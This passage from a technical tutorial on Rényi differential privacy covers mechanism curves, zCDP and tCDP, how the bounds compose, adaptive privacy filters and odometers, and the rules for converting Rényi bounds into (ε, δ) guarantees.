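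The bound must hold in both directions because the divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a mechanism publishes a person's record with probability δ = 10⁻⁵ and otherwise publishes nothing, and that D contains Alice's record but D′ does not. The output can contain her record when the input is D but never when it is D′, so the divergence from D to D′ is infinite at every order. The divergence from D′ to D is about 10⁻⁵. The mechanism satisfies (0, 10⁻⁵)-DP, but it has no finite Rényi bound.

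### The curve of Gaussian noise

Suppose a true answer is 1 on D and 0 on D′, and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Written as an integral over outputs t, the average inside the logarithm is

∫ P(t)^α · Q(t)^(1−α) dt = 1/(σ√(2π)) · ∫ exp( −[α(t − 1)² + (1 − α)t²] / (2σ²) ) dt.

The square bracket simplifies in two steps:

α(t − 1)² + (1 − α)t² = t² − 2αt + α = (t − α)² − α(α − 1).

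The term α(α − 1) does not depend on t, so it comes out of the integral as the factor exp(α(α − 1)/(2σ²)). What remains is the density of a normal distribution with mean α and standard deviation σ, which integrates to 1. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

R(α) = α/(2σ²).

The same formula holds for a gradient with millions of coordinates if σ is measured in units of the L2 sensitivity. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so one can rotate the axes until the two true answers differ along a single axis, and only the length of the difference matters. The formula applies to a release that uses all the data. Drawing random batches, as DP-SGD does, lowers and bends the curve.

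A difference of length 2 would make the divergence four times as large as a difference of length 1, because the divergence grows with the square of the length. So if two records change and each moves the answer by 1 in the same direction, the divergence is twice the sum of the two separate ones. The Rényi divergence therefore violates the triangle inequality and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

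The derivation also shows which outputs determine the divergence at each order. The normal density that remains in the integral is centred on t = α, so with σ = 4 the divergence of order 10 depends mostly on outputs near 10, and that of order 100 on outputs near 100. On D, an output above 100 has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁵. At high orders, the Gaussian curve therefore depends on outputs that will never occur in practice. An accountant can leave those orders out, but pure differential privacy does not allow such an omission.

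### The curves of Laplace noise and randomised response

Mironov also derived the curves of two mechanisms that satisfy pure differential privacy. For randomised response that reports the true bit with probability p,

R(α) = ln( p^α (1 − p)^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α p^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

For Laplace noise of scale b on an answer with sensitivity 1,

R(α) = ln( α/(2α − 1) · e^((α−1)/b) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) · e^(−α/b) ) / (α − 1).

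The table compares the three mechanisms at similar strengths: randomised response with ε = 0.25 (p = 0.562), Laplace noise with b = 4 (also ε = 0.25), and Gaussian noise with σ = 4.

| Order α | Randomised response, ε = 0.25 | Laplace noise, b = 4 | Gaussian noise, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average loss) | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.187 | 0.180 | 0.313 |
| 100 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 3.125 |
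| ∞ (maximum loss) | 0.25 | 0.25 | ∞ |

At orders 1 and 2, the curves for the three mechanisms are hard to tell apart. The Gaussian curve keeps rising and passes 0.25 at order 8, while the other two flatten out below that value.

### What the shape of a curve shows

At order 1, the curve's height is the mean of the privacy loss and its slope is half the variance. The three mechanisms in the table have nearly the same mean and variance, so their curves nearly coincide near order 1. At higher orders, the curve depends increasingly on the tail of the privacy loss distribution.

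A bound at any single order already limits the tail. If e^((α−1)L) has an average of at most e^((α−1)R(α)), it can only rarely be much larger than that. Markov's inequality makes this precise:

P[L > t] ≤ e^(−(α−1)(t − R(α))).

For a fixed α, the right side shrinks exponentially as t grows, by a factor of e^(α−1) for each unit of loss. It shrinks faster at higher orders, but R(α) is also larger, so the best order depends on t.

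For Gaussian noise with σ = 4, the bound at order 10 implies that the privacy loss exceeds 1 with probability at most 2 × 10⁻³ and exceeds 2 with probability at most 3 × 10⁻⁷. The best orders for these thresholds, 16.5 and 32.5, lower the bounds to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The true probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Using the whole curve therefore gives a much tighter bound than using one order, especially for large losses, but even the best order overstates these probabilities by a factor of 10 to 20.

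A curve that stays below a straight line ρα at every order gives a tail like that of a normal distribution. Choosing the best α for each t turns Markov's bound into

P[L > t] ≤ e^(−(t−ρ)²/(4ρ)) for t ≥ ρ.

If the curve levels off as the order increases, as both curves in the table do, the privacy loss has a hard maximum. The lower the order at which the curve climbs, the more likely large losses are. The flag mechanism's curve rises from 0.032 at order 1 to 7.8 at order 2 and 13.1 at order 10, close to its maximum of 13.8.

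Some curves become infinite at a finite order because the tail of the loss decays only exponentially. Gaussian noise can have such a tail if its variance depends on the data. Suppose the variance is 10% larger on D than on D′. Extreme outputs are then so much more likely on D than on D′ that the divergence from D to D′ is finite only below order 11. No straight line bounds this mechanism's curve at every order, although its bounds at low orders may still be good.

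### How the definition developed

Several groups arrived at the Rényi divergence within about two years, starting from the problem of adding up many releases. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, began with the observation that earlier accounts were strict in the wrong place. To keep the total loss of many queries small, they capped the loss of each query at a tiny value, although a somewhat larger loss on one query would do little harm. Dwork and Rothblum dropped the cap. Their definition has two conditions: the mean loss is at most μ, and the deviations from the mean are no more spread out than a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. In symbols, the second condition is

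E[e^(λ(L − E[L]))] ≤ e^(λ²τ²/2) for every real number λ.

Gaussian noise meets both conditions with μ = 1/(2σ²) and τ = 1/σ. A mechanism with any chance of an infinite loss fails. This excludes many algorithms that first run a noisy test of whether the dataset is safe for a certain computation, then release a result that is private only if the test was right.

Dwork and Rothblum shared a draft with Bun and Steinke (2016), who, in their own *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, restated the idea with the Rényi divergence. A mechanism satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy, or ρ-zCDP, if

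D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every α > 1 and every adjacent pair.

zCDP uses one parameter instead of two and limits how far the privacy loss strays from zero rather than from its own mean. Any mechanism that meets Dwork and Rothblum's 2016 conditions with μ and τ has a Rényi curve on or below the line μ − τ²/2 + ατ²/2. For Gaussian noise, the constant term μ − τ²/2 is zero, so ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the bound is exact at every order. Bun and Steinke gave an example in which post-processing breaks Dwork and Rothblum's guarantee, though never by more than a constant factor. zCDP does not have this problem because post-processing cannot raise a Rényi divergence.

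zCDP is still a strong requirement because its linear bound must hold at every order. Bun and Steinke proved that an accurate histogram over k possible values needs a dataset whose size grows with √(ln k) under zCDP, while under (ε, δ)-DP the required size need not depend on k. Random sampling also can't make ρ much smaller, because extreme outputs dominate the high orders and sampling reduces their loss by a much smaller proportion. Suppose a mechanism counts the records with some property in a random 1% of the data, and only one record in the full dataset has it. Sampling reduces a loss of 0.5 to about 0.006, but it reduces a loss of 10 only to 5.4.

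Abadi and colleagues needed to account for this kind of sampling in DP-SGD. Their moments accountant, also published in 2016, bounds ln E[e^(λL)] separately for a range of whole numbers λ. Dividing this logarithm by λ gives the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1. They used these bounds in intermediate steps but stated their results as (ε, δ) pairs.

Mironov proposed in 2017 to use the internal quantity as the guarantee. RDP sets a separate bound at each order, and these bounds are related only by the mathematics of the divergence. The curve of bounds across orders can be a line, flatten out, bend upwards or stop at a finite order. This makes RDP less restrictive than zCDP. It also allows more accurate calculations, because an accountant can use the mechanism's own curve instead of a line above it.

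A year later, Bun, Dwork and colleagues (2018), in *Composable and Versatile Privacy via Truncated CDP*, looked for a definition that kept the simplicity of a line but allowed for sampling. Truncated concentrated differential privacy, or (ρ, ω)-tCDP, requires

D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every α between 1 and ω.

With ω = ∞, this is zCDP. With a finite ω, the loss has a normal-like tail up to about 2ρω and an exponential tail beyond it. For Gaussian noise with σ = 4 on a random 1% of the data, the subsampling theorem bounds the divergence by about 0.00004α up to order 37, compared with 0.031α without sampling. For histograms over k possible values, the relaxed tail also allows noise that looks Gaussian in the middle but has far thinner tails, so the error can grow with ln ln k instead of √(ln k).

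| Definition | Condition for every adjacent pair | Tail of the privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pure ε-DP | D_∞ ≤ ε | None beyond ε |
| Concentrated DP (Dwork and Rothblum) | Mean loss at most μ, deviations bounded by τ | Like a normal distribution, around the mean |
| ρ-zCDP | D_α ≤ ρα at all orders above 1 | Like a normal distribution |
| (ρ, ω)-tCDP | D_α ≤ ρα at orders between 1 and ω | Like a normal distribution at first, then exponential |
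| RDP at a single order α | D_α ≤ R(α) | Exponential |

The last row describes a weaker guarantee than a full Rényi curve. Suppose an engineer knows only that the divergence of order 10 is at most 0.3125, the value for Gaussian noise with σ = 4. Randomised response with ε = 0.37 also meets this bound, and its average loss is 0.068. A tCDP guarantee with the same bound at order 10 has ρ = 0.03125, which limits the average loss to less than half that of randomised response. RDP gives the same assurance only if the engineer also records bounds at low orders, so Rényi accountants track several orders.

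## How do Rényi bounds add up across releases?

At any given order α, the Rényi bounds of successive releases add. If one release has the bound R₁(α) and a second has the bound R₂(α), then publishing both gives a divergence of order α of at most R₁(α) + R₂(α). This also holds when the second release depends on the output of the first, as it does in training.

### The proof

Mironov's proof rearranges one integral. Let P₁(x) be the density of the first output on D, and P₂(y|x) the density of the second output when the first was x. Q₁ and Q₂ are the same densities on D′. The two outputs together have the density P₁(x)·P₂(y|x) on D, so the definition of the divergence gives

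e^((α−1)D_α) = ∫∫ [P₁(x)·P₂(y|x)]^α · [Q₁(x)·Q₂(y|x)]^(1−α) dy dx.

The factors that contain only x stay constant while y varies, so they can move out of the inner integral:

∫ P₁(x)^α · Q₁(x)^(1−α) · { ∫ P₂(y|x)^α · Q₂(y|x)^(1−α) dy } dx.

For a fixed x, the expression in curly brackets is the same integral for the second release alone. It is at most e^((α−1)R₂(α)) because the second release satisfies the same bound for every x, even if its computation depends on x. This is the only step in the proof that involves adaptivity. The constant e^((α−1)R₂(α)) then comes out of the outer integral, and the remaining integral is at most e^((α−1)R₁(α)). Taking the logarithm of the product and dividing by α − 1 gives R₁(α) + R₂(α). Repeating the argument covers any number of releases.

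Both bounds need the same α, because the exponents α and 1 − α apply to the joint density as a whole. A bound at order 20 also holds at order 10, since the divergence never falls as the order rises, but a bound at order 10 does not imply one at order 20.

For independent releases and a fixed pair of datasets, the divergences add exactly. The sum of the worst-case bounds is too large when no single record is the worst case for every release. In DP-SGD, for example, the sum is calculated as if one example's gradient had the full length C whenever the example is in a batch.

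Rényi bounds add linearly, as pure guarantees do, but for small losses R(α) is on the scale of the variance of the privacy loss. When R grows in proportion to the number of releases, the spread of the loss therefore grows only with the square root of that number. Under pure differential privacy, 10,000 randomised responses, each with ε = 0.01, have a total ε of 100. At low orders, each response has a Rényi curve of about 0.00005α, and together they have about 0.5α, the curve of a single Gaussian release with σ = 1.

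### Keeping a vector of orders

The best order depends on the whole run, so an accountant tracks several. It computes R(α) for each release at a fixed list of orders and sums the values across releases at each order. At the end, it converts every total to an ε and keeps the smallest. Each total is a valid bound on the same run, so choosing among them at the end does not weaken the privacy guarantee, provided that the engineer fixed the R(α) curves of all the releases in advance.

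The table sums the Rényi bounds of the three mechanisms whose curves appeared earlier. Its last column gives ε from the simplest conversion, ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Order α | Gaussian, σ = 4 | Laplace, b = 4 | Randomised response, ε = 0.25 | Total R(α) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 11.69 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 4.18 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
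| 16 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.46 | 1.83 |
| 64 | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2.48 | 2.66 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 | ∞ | ∞ |

Order 16 gives the smallest ε, 1.69. The best order of all is about 19, which would give 1.66.

For only three releases, the Rényi total is worse than plain addition. The Gaussian release alone satisfies ε = 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and adding 0.25 for each of the other two gives 1.43. With ten copies of each release, the Rényi total is better, giving 7.2 at order 4 compared with 15.6 for plain addition. Order 16, the best choice for three releases, would give 9.9 for thirty.

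Mironov tested how much looser the bounds become when only a few orders are considered. Each round combined a randomised response that was truthful 52% of the time, Laplace noise of scale 20 and Gaussian noise with σ = 10. For up to 100 rounds, Mironov bounded how much likelier an event could be on an adjacent dataset, for events with probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and one in a million. One set of bounds used the best possible order, and the other used the best from a list of 13, made up of ∞ and twelve orders from 1.5 to 64 with wider gaps towards the top. The two sets were nearly identical. After 100 rounds, the best order for the one-in-a-million event is about 3.8, which limits the increase to a factor of about 525. Order 4, the nearest on the list, limits it to about 528.

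Checking only a list of orders loosens the bound slightly, because the bound changes slowly near the best order. The loss is larger when the best order falls outside the list's range. For example, with 64 as the highest finite order and δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple conversion never gives an ε below 0.18 for Gaussian noise, however little the run reveals.

Two teams that use the same list of orders can also publish their vectors of totals and add them later, even if they didn't coordinate their releases or if they used different versions of the data.

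### When the noise depends on earlier results

Standard DP-SGD satisfies the conditions of the composition rule because the engineer sets σ, q and T before training. Choosing them during the run would often be useful, for example to add more noise while the model is improving quickly. The bound on the second release would then be a function of x, so the proof could not treat it as a constant. Using the bound's largest possible value would be safe, but every run would then be assigned the privacy loss of the least private choice available.

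*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter is a rule that stops the releases before their total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget. A privacy odometer gives a running bound on that total and lets the analyst decide when to stop. The paper's filter for (ε, δ) guarantees had a bound that grew at the same rate as the advanced composition theorem's but with large constants, which *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) largely removed.

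The Rényi version is much simpler. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) proves that adding the bounds at a fixed order is a valid filter. Before each release, the filter adds that release's bound to the bounds already spent and halts if the sum would exceed the budget B. The whole interaction then has a divergence of at most B, even if the analyst chose each noise level after seeing all the earlier results.

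Lécuyer (2021), in *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy*, proved the same result by extending Mironov's integral:

1. Start with the innermost integral, over the output of the last release n. It is at most e^((α−1)R_n), where R_n may depend on all the earlier outputs.
2. The filter ensures that R_n is at most B − R₁ − … − R_(n−1), so the integral is at most e^((α−1)(B − R₁ − … − R_(n−1))).
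3. The analyst chose R_(n−1) before seeing output n − 1. The new bound therefore does not depend on that output and can move outside the integral over it.
4. That integral contributes at most e^((α−1)R_(n−1)), which cancels R_(n−1) in the exponent. Repeating this for every release leaves e^((α−1)B).

Feldman and Zrnic's proof also covers a random stopping time. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) extends the filter to interactive mechanisms that run at the same time, again for any fixed Rényi order.

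For filters that track several orders, Feldman and Zrnic's rule allows releases only while every order is within its budget, which gives a valid bound at each order. Lécuyer's more permissive rule sets each order's budget to the value that converts to the target ε and allows releases while at least one order is within budget. *Cohere* (2023), a system for managing privacy budgets across many analyses, also uses Lécuyer's rule.

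Lécuyer's proof of the permissive rule has a gap. The single-order theorem applies only to an order that stays within budget on every run. The permissive rule ensures only that some order is within budget at the end of each run, and which order that is can depend on the outputs. It can be order 16 after one set of outputs and order 4 after another. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, therefore state that a Rényi filter must in general fix α before it starts. Dividing δ by the number of orders repairs the permissive rule, because the failure probabilities of the separate orders then add up to at most δ. For 13 orders, this adds ln(13)/(α − 1) to ε, which is 0.17 at order 16 and 0.85 at order 4. The problem does not arise if the analyst tracks only the zCDP parameter ρ of each release, because the stopping rule is then the same at every order.

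Adaptive noise can improve a model at the same nominal privacy budget. Lécuyer trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and every ten epochs (passes over the data) released a noisy count of the correctly classified training images. If the count had clearly risen, the program increased the gradient noise for the next ten epochs. Otherwise, it reduced the noise towards its original level. The privacy budget this saved allowed up to three times as many epochs, and average accuracy over five runs rose from 54.6% to 57.2%.

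### Why a running total costs more

An odometer's bound must hold whenever the analyst stops, and the analyst may decide to stop based on the outputs. The privacy loss behaves like a random walk. At a time fixed in advance, it is rarely far above its average, but someone who watches the walk for long enough will see an unusually high point and can stop there. A bound that holds at all times must therefore be somewhat larger than one for a single fixed time. Rogers and colleagues proved that no odometer can avoid this increase.

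Lécuyer built an odometer from a series of filters, each with twice the budget of the one before. At any moment, the bound comes from the smallest filter that would have allowed all the releases so far. The f-th filter has failure probability δ/(2f²), and these probabilities add up to less than δ. Dividing δ this way adds ln(2f²)/(α − 1) to the bound at order α, plus a term for the number of orders.

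In Lécuyer's tests, the odometer gave a lower ε when training stopped early. Fine-tuning a pretrained image model for a planned 50 epochs had an ε of 5.76. An engineer who stopped at epoch 20 because accuracy had levelled off would still have to report 5.76 under the ordinary account, but could report 4.7 with the odometer. Reaching 80% accuracy took six epochs, with an ε of 3.24. Starting with twice the noise and lowering it whenever progress stalled took up to eight epochs but reduced ε to 1.45.

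### A separate account for each person

Most records lose less privacy than the worst-case bound allows. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation σC and a record's clipped gradient has length g, its Rényi bound for that step is αg²/(2σ²C²). A gradient of half the maximum length C therefore has a quarter of the worst-case bound. These individual bounds depend on earlier outputs, because the gradients do, so adding them up requires a filter.

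Feldman and Zrnic's individual filter keeps a separate total for every record and leaves a record out of further computations once its budget is gone. They applied it to gradient descent that uses all the data at every step. A budget that covers 100 steps at full length C lasts 400 steps if a record's gradients have length C/2. When little budget remains, the algorithm clips the record's gradient further to fit. *S-BDT* (2023) uses the same filter to train boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one model.

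Each record's individual privacy loss has to be the worst case over all datasets that contain the record. Using the actual dataset would give smaller values, but then one person's record could affect everyone else's losses, and so who stays in the computation. Removing that person once their privacy budget ran out would not stop their record from leaking information this way. With the worst-case definition, each person's status depends only on their own record and the published outputs.

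Each total is sensitive because it depends on the person's record, so the data holder can tell each person their own total but cannot publish the list. The method can also change what the model learns, because the examples with the largest gradients, often those the model fits worst, run out of budget first.

### Counting the loss that actually occurred

The filters described so far add up bounds on mechanisms, even if the actual outputs revealed very little. Taylor and colleagues instead track the privacy loss of the outputs. They first show why a filter can't simply compute the loss so far and allow another release if the chance of exceeding ε is at most δ. A mechanism that publishes a secret record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, passes this test. As long as it publishes nothing, the loss so far is zero, so the filter keeps allowing new attempts until the mechanism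 eventually publishes the record, which is certain to happen.

Their own filter avoids this by looking one release ahead, setting a maximum number of releases and dividing δ among the ways it could fail. It works for any mechanism, including those with no finite Rényi bound. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) uses the same distinction to classify odometers by whether they need only the specifications set in advance, the mechanisms actually chosen, or the outputs.

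### When adaptive choice is free

The Rényi filter lets the analyst choose privacy parameters during the run without loosening the privacy bound, provided that the Rényi order is fixed. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter can exceed its budget if it instead tracks the exact distribution of the privacy loss and stops when the composed distribution no longer fits the budget. They call this the natural filter.

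Their explanation uses a two-round game. The analyst makes release A, sees the output, and then chooses either A again or a different release, C. Suppose that A followed by A fits the budget, and so does A followed by C. The filter allows both, so the analyst can choose whichever is more revealing given the first output. This strategy can reveal more than the budget allows, even though each fixed sequence stays within it.

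With single numbers, the choice gives no advantage, because the larger of a + a and a + c is always a plus the larger of a and c. A Rényi bound at a fixed order is a single number, so the filter is safe. Whole distributions can't always be ranked this way, because neither may be more revealing in every respect. For example, one randomised response at ε = 1.5 is better for guessing the secret bit than two at ε = 1, with a success rate of 82% against 73%. But the two responses agree about 61% of the time, and the loss then has magnitude 2, which the single response never reaches.

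Regehr and colleagues prove that this is the deciding condition. Apart from some degenerate mechanisms that nobody uses in practice, the natural filter is free for every budget only if all combinations of the allowed releases can be ranked from less to more revealing. Gaussian releases pass because any combination of them is equivalent to a single Gaussian release. Pure ε-DP releases pass for two rounds but not for three. General (ε, δ) releases fail even if the budget is also an (ε, δ) pair. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) independently reached a similar ranking result, but Regehr and colleagues found a gap in its proof, and closing it requires a stronger assumption.

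The failure is limited when releases are symmetric, meaning equally revealing in both directions. For k rounds of such releases, the natural filter with budget (ε, δ) still satisfies (χ(ε + 1), χδ)-DP, where the factor χ grows only with log k · log(1/δ) for ε of 1 or more. This is little help to an engineer who needs a specific privacy guarantee, because with k = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the product of the logarithms is already about 106, before any constant.

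Regehr and colleagues also show how to build filters that do work. After each release, the filter replaces the budget with a smaller one, chosen so that the new budget and the release together never exceed the old budget. The Rényi filter does this by subtraction. For budgets stated in Gaussian differential privacy, which compares a mechanism with a single Gaussian release, their new filter uses the largest Gaussian budget that still fits. With many small pure-DP releases and a large budget, it allows about 57% more releases than the earlier Gaussian filter, and asymptotically as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance.

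## How does a Rényi curve become an (ε, δ) guarantee, and what is lost?

After the last release, a Rényi accountant has one total R(α) for each order α. Engineers usually publish an (ε, δ) pair, so the accountant has to convert these totals, which usually makes the guarantee look weaker than it is.

An example with a known answer shows how much is lost in the conversion. Suppose an engineer publishes 100 numbers computed from the same data. One record can change each number by 1, the Gaussian noise has σ = 20, and the target δ is 10⁻⁵. Each release has the Rényi curve α/800, so the total is 0.125α. The privacy losses of the releases are independent and normal, so their sum is normal with mean 0.125 and standard deviation 0.5. A single Gaussian release with σ = 2 has exactly this loss, so the formula for one release gives ε = 1.99 for all 100. A good conversion should come close to that number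 from the curve alone.

### The standard rule and the best order

By Markov's inequality, the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most e^(−(α−1)(ε−R(α))). If this probability is at most δ, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives −(α − 1)(ε − R(α)) = ln δ, and therefore

ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

This is the simple conversion from the previous section, which Mironov stated for RDP in 2017.

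As the order α increases, R(α) rises and the second term shrinks. At a low order, the average of e^((α−1)L) gives little extra weight to large losses, so it only weakly constrains events as rare as one in 100,000. At a high order, the average depends mostly on losses much rarer than that, which the chosen δ already allows. The table shows both terms for the 100 releases, along with a tighter rule derived below.

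| Order α | R(α) | ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) | ε, standard rule | ε, tighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 11.51 | 11.76 | 10.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.84 | 4.34 | 3.59 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 3.05 | 2.51 |
| 9.6 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 2.54 | 2.17 |
| 10.6 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 2.52 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 0.61 | 3.11 | 2.90 |
| 64 | 8.00 | 0.18 | 8.18 | 8.10 |

For a straight curve ρα, the best order has a formula. The slope of the first term is ρ and that of the second is −ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)². They cancel at α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ), and putting this order back into the rule gives

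ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

This is Bun and Steinke's standard conversion from zCDP. With ρ = 0.125, the best order is 10.6 and ε is 2.52.

The best order falls as the number of releases grows, from about 97 for one of these releases to about 4 for 1,000. Tightening δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the best order for the 100 releases to 14.6, but it raises ε by only one, to 3.52. That small increase is a good reason to choose a small δ.

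### A tighter rule

The standard rule charges every loss above ε in full, although (ε, δ)-DP requires only that the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) be at most δ. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, used this to improve the rule:

1. The accountant knows a bound on the average of e^((α−1)L), namely e^((α−1)R(α)). It needs a bound on the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)).
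2. Look for the smallest constant c that makes max(0, 1 − e^(ε−z)) ≤ c · e^((α−1)z) true for every possible loss z.
3. Calculus shows that the two sides touch at z = ε + ln(α/(α − 1)), which gives c = e^(−(α−1)ε) · (1/α) · (1 − 1/α)^(α−1).
4. Averaging both sides over the privacy loss gives δ = e^((α−1)(R(α)−ε)) · (1/α) · (1 − 1/α)^(α−1).

Solving for ε gives the tighter rule:

ε = R(α) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

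The standard rule has the same form with c = e^(−(α−1)ε). The gain is therefore the factor (1/α)(1 − 1/α)^(α−1) in step 4. At order 9.6 this factor is about 1/25, so the same Rényi bound and the same ε give a δ about 25 times smaller.

For the 100 releases, the tighter rule lowers the best order slightly, to 9.6, and reduces ε from 2.52 to 2.17. The improvement looks larger if the engineer fixes ε at 2 and computes δ. The standard rule gives 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, the tighter rule gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the true value is 9.4 × 10⁻⁶. Bun and Steinke had already proved an intermediate bound for zCDP in 2016, which would give an ε of 2.27 here.

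The rule uses the same totals, so it requires no extra accounting. It also helps when the accountant's list of orders is too short. With 64 as the highest finite order, it lowers the smallest ε obtainable for Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵ from 0.18 to 0.10.

### The best rule for a single order

A conversion rule that starts from a Rényi bound at one order can be improved further, though usually not by much. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues, 2020) derives the best possible rule. The paper shows that examining mechanisms with only two outputs is enough, because no other mechanism can have a larger δ for the same Rényi bound.

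Suppose such a mechanism raises a flag with probability p on D and with probability q on D′. For a chosen ε, it needs a slack of exactly δ if p − e^ε · q = δ, so q has to be (p − δ)e^(−ε). Many values of p are possible, and each gives a different Rényi divergence. The one with the smallest divergence marks the point at which a violation becomes possible. Any mechanism with a bound R(α) no larger than this divergence satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. In symbols, the condition is

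R(α) ≤ ε + ln( min over p of [ p^α (p − δ)^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (e^ε − p + δ)^(1−α) ] ) / (α − 1),

where p runs from δ to 1. The first term in the square bracket comes from the flag and the second from its absence. If the second term is left out, the minimum lies at p = αδ and the condition turns into the tighter rule. So the tighter rule gives up only the contribution of the unflagged runs. For the 100 releases at order 9.6, this contribution changes ε by less than 0.00001.

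Canonne and colleagues implemented both rules and got very similar results in the settings they cared about. The optimal rule was numerically unstable for small δ, which they describe as a significant practical problem, so the simpler formula is the sensible default.

The optimal rule matters when R(α) is close to zero and the accountant has only a low order to work with. At order 2 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the tighter rule gives ε = 7.82 even for a mechanism that reveals nothing at all. Asoodeh and colleagues derived a second closed formula for such cases,

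ε = ln( 1 + (e^((α−1)R(α)) − 1)/(αδ) ) / (α − 1),

which goes to zero with R(α). For R(2) = 0.001, it gives an ε of 1.79 instead of 7.82.

They also tested their improved conversion on up to 1,000 releases of the same kind as in the running comparison, with σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It lowered ε by up to 0.75 compared with the standard rule. Above ε = 6, this allowed about 100 more releases for the same ε. At 1,000 releases, the standard rule gives ε = 8.84 and the improved conversion gives 8.08, while the exact value is 7.51.

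### The same releases without a Rényi curve

An engineer could instead give each release its own (ε, δ) pair and add up the pairs. The results are much worse.

| Method for 100 releases, σ = 20, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Basic composition, textbook ε for each release | 28.6 |
| Advanced composition, textbook ε for each release | 24.3 |
| Advanced composition, exact ε for each release | 16.5 |
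| Exact rule for pairs, exact ε for each release | 11.4 |
| Standard Rényi rule | 2.52 |
| Tighter Rényi rule | 2.17 |
| Exact value | 1.99 |

For basic composition, each release gets a δ of 10⁻⁷, and the textbook formula gives an ε of 0.286 per release. For advanced composition, half of the total δ goes to the theorem's δ′. Each release then gets a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the same formula gives an ε of 0.292.

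About a third of the 24.3 comes from the loose textbook formula for one Gaussian release, not from composition. The exact formula gives an ε of 0.222 at δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, and with that value the advanced composition theorem gives 16.5, which is 7.8 lower. Comparisons that attribute the full 24.3 to the theorem therefore overstate how loose it is.

Replacing the theorem with the exact rule of Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath lowers the total ε by another 5.1, to 11.4. This is the lowest possible total for (ε, δ) pairs with this division of δ, but it is still more than five times the tighter Rényi result, because the accountant has to choose a point in the tail for every release.

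### Two error rates

The gap between 2.17 and 1.99 is small, but no better formula can close it. We can see why by considering an attacker who looks at the published numbers and guesses whether a certain person's record was in the data. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it. The false-positive rate x is the probability of guessing "in" when the record is absent, and the false-negative rate y is the probability of guessing "out" when it is present.

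Differential privacy keeps both rates from being small together. Applied to the event that the attacker guesses "in", the (ε, δ) inequality becomes

1 − y ≤ e^ε · x + δ.

On a graph of 1 − y against x, this bound is a straight line with slope e^ε that starts at height δ, and every attack must lie on or below it.

A Rényi bound limits the same two rates with a curve. The guess is a single bit computed from the output, and post-processing cannot raise the divergence. The distributions of this bit on D and D′ must therefore also respect the bound, which means that

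(1 − y)^α · x^(1−α) + y^α · (1 − x)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)R(α)),

and that the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Converting the Rényi bound to an (ε, δ) pair means finding a straight line that lies above all the points allowed by this condition.

Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019) were the first to state the tighter rule, in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, and they found it by drawing this line. They dropped the second term on the left, which leaves the simpler curve 1 − y = (e^(R(α)) · x)^(1−1/α). The best line starting at height δ just touches this curve, and its slope gives the ε of the tighter rule. Mironov's proof of the standard rule uses the same curve but shows that 1 − y is at most the larger of e^ε · x and δ. Since (ε, δ)-DP allows the sum of the two, Mironov's line passes above the curve without touching it.

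Balle and colleagues conjectured that tangents to the full boundary, with both terms kept, would give the optimal conversion from a single Rényi order. Asoodeh and colleagues then found the optimal conversion using the joint range of two divergences instead.

### The limit of any conversion

A mechanism usually has Rényi bounds at many orders. Each order rules out some pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates, so an attack can achieve only the pairs that every order allows. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* that no conversion based only on the Rényi curve can rule out more pairs. An f-differential privacy guarantee is a curve that gives the lowest false-negative rate an attack could have at each false-positive rate.

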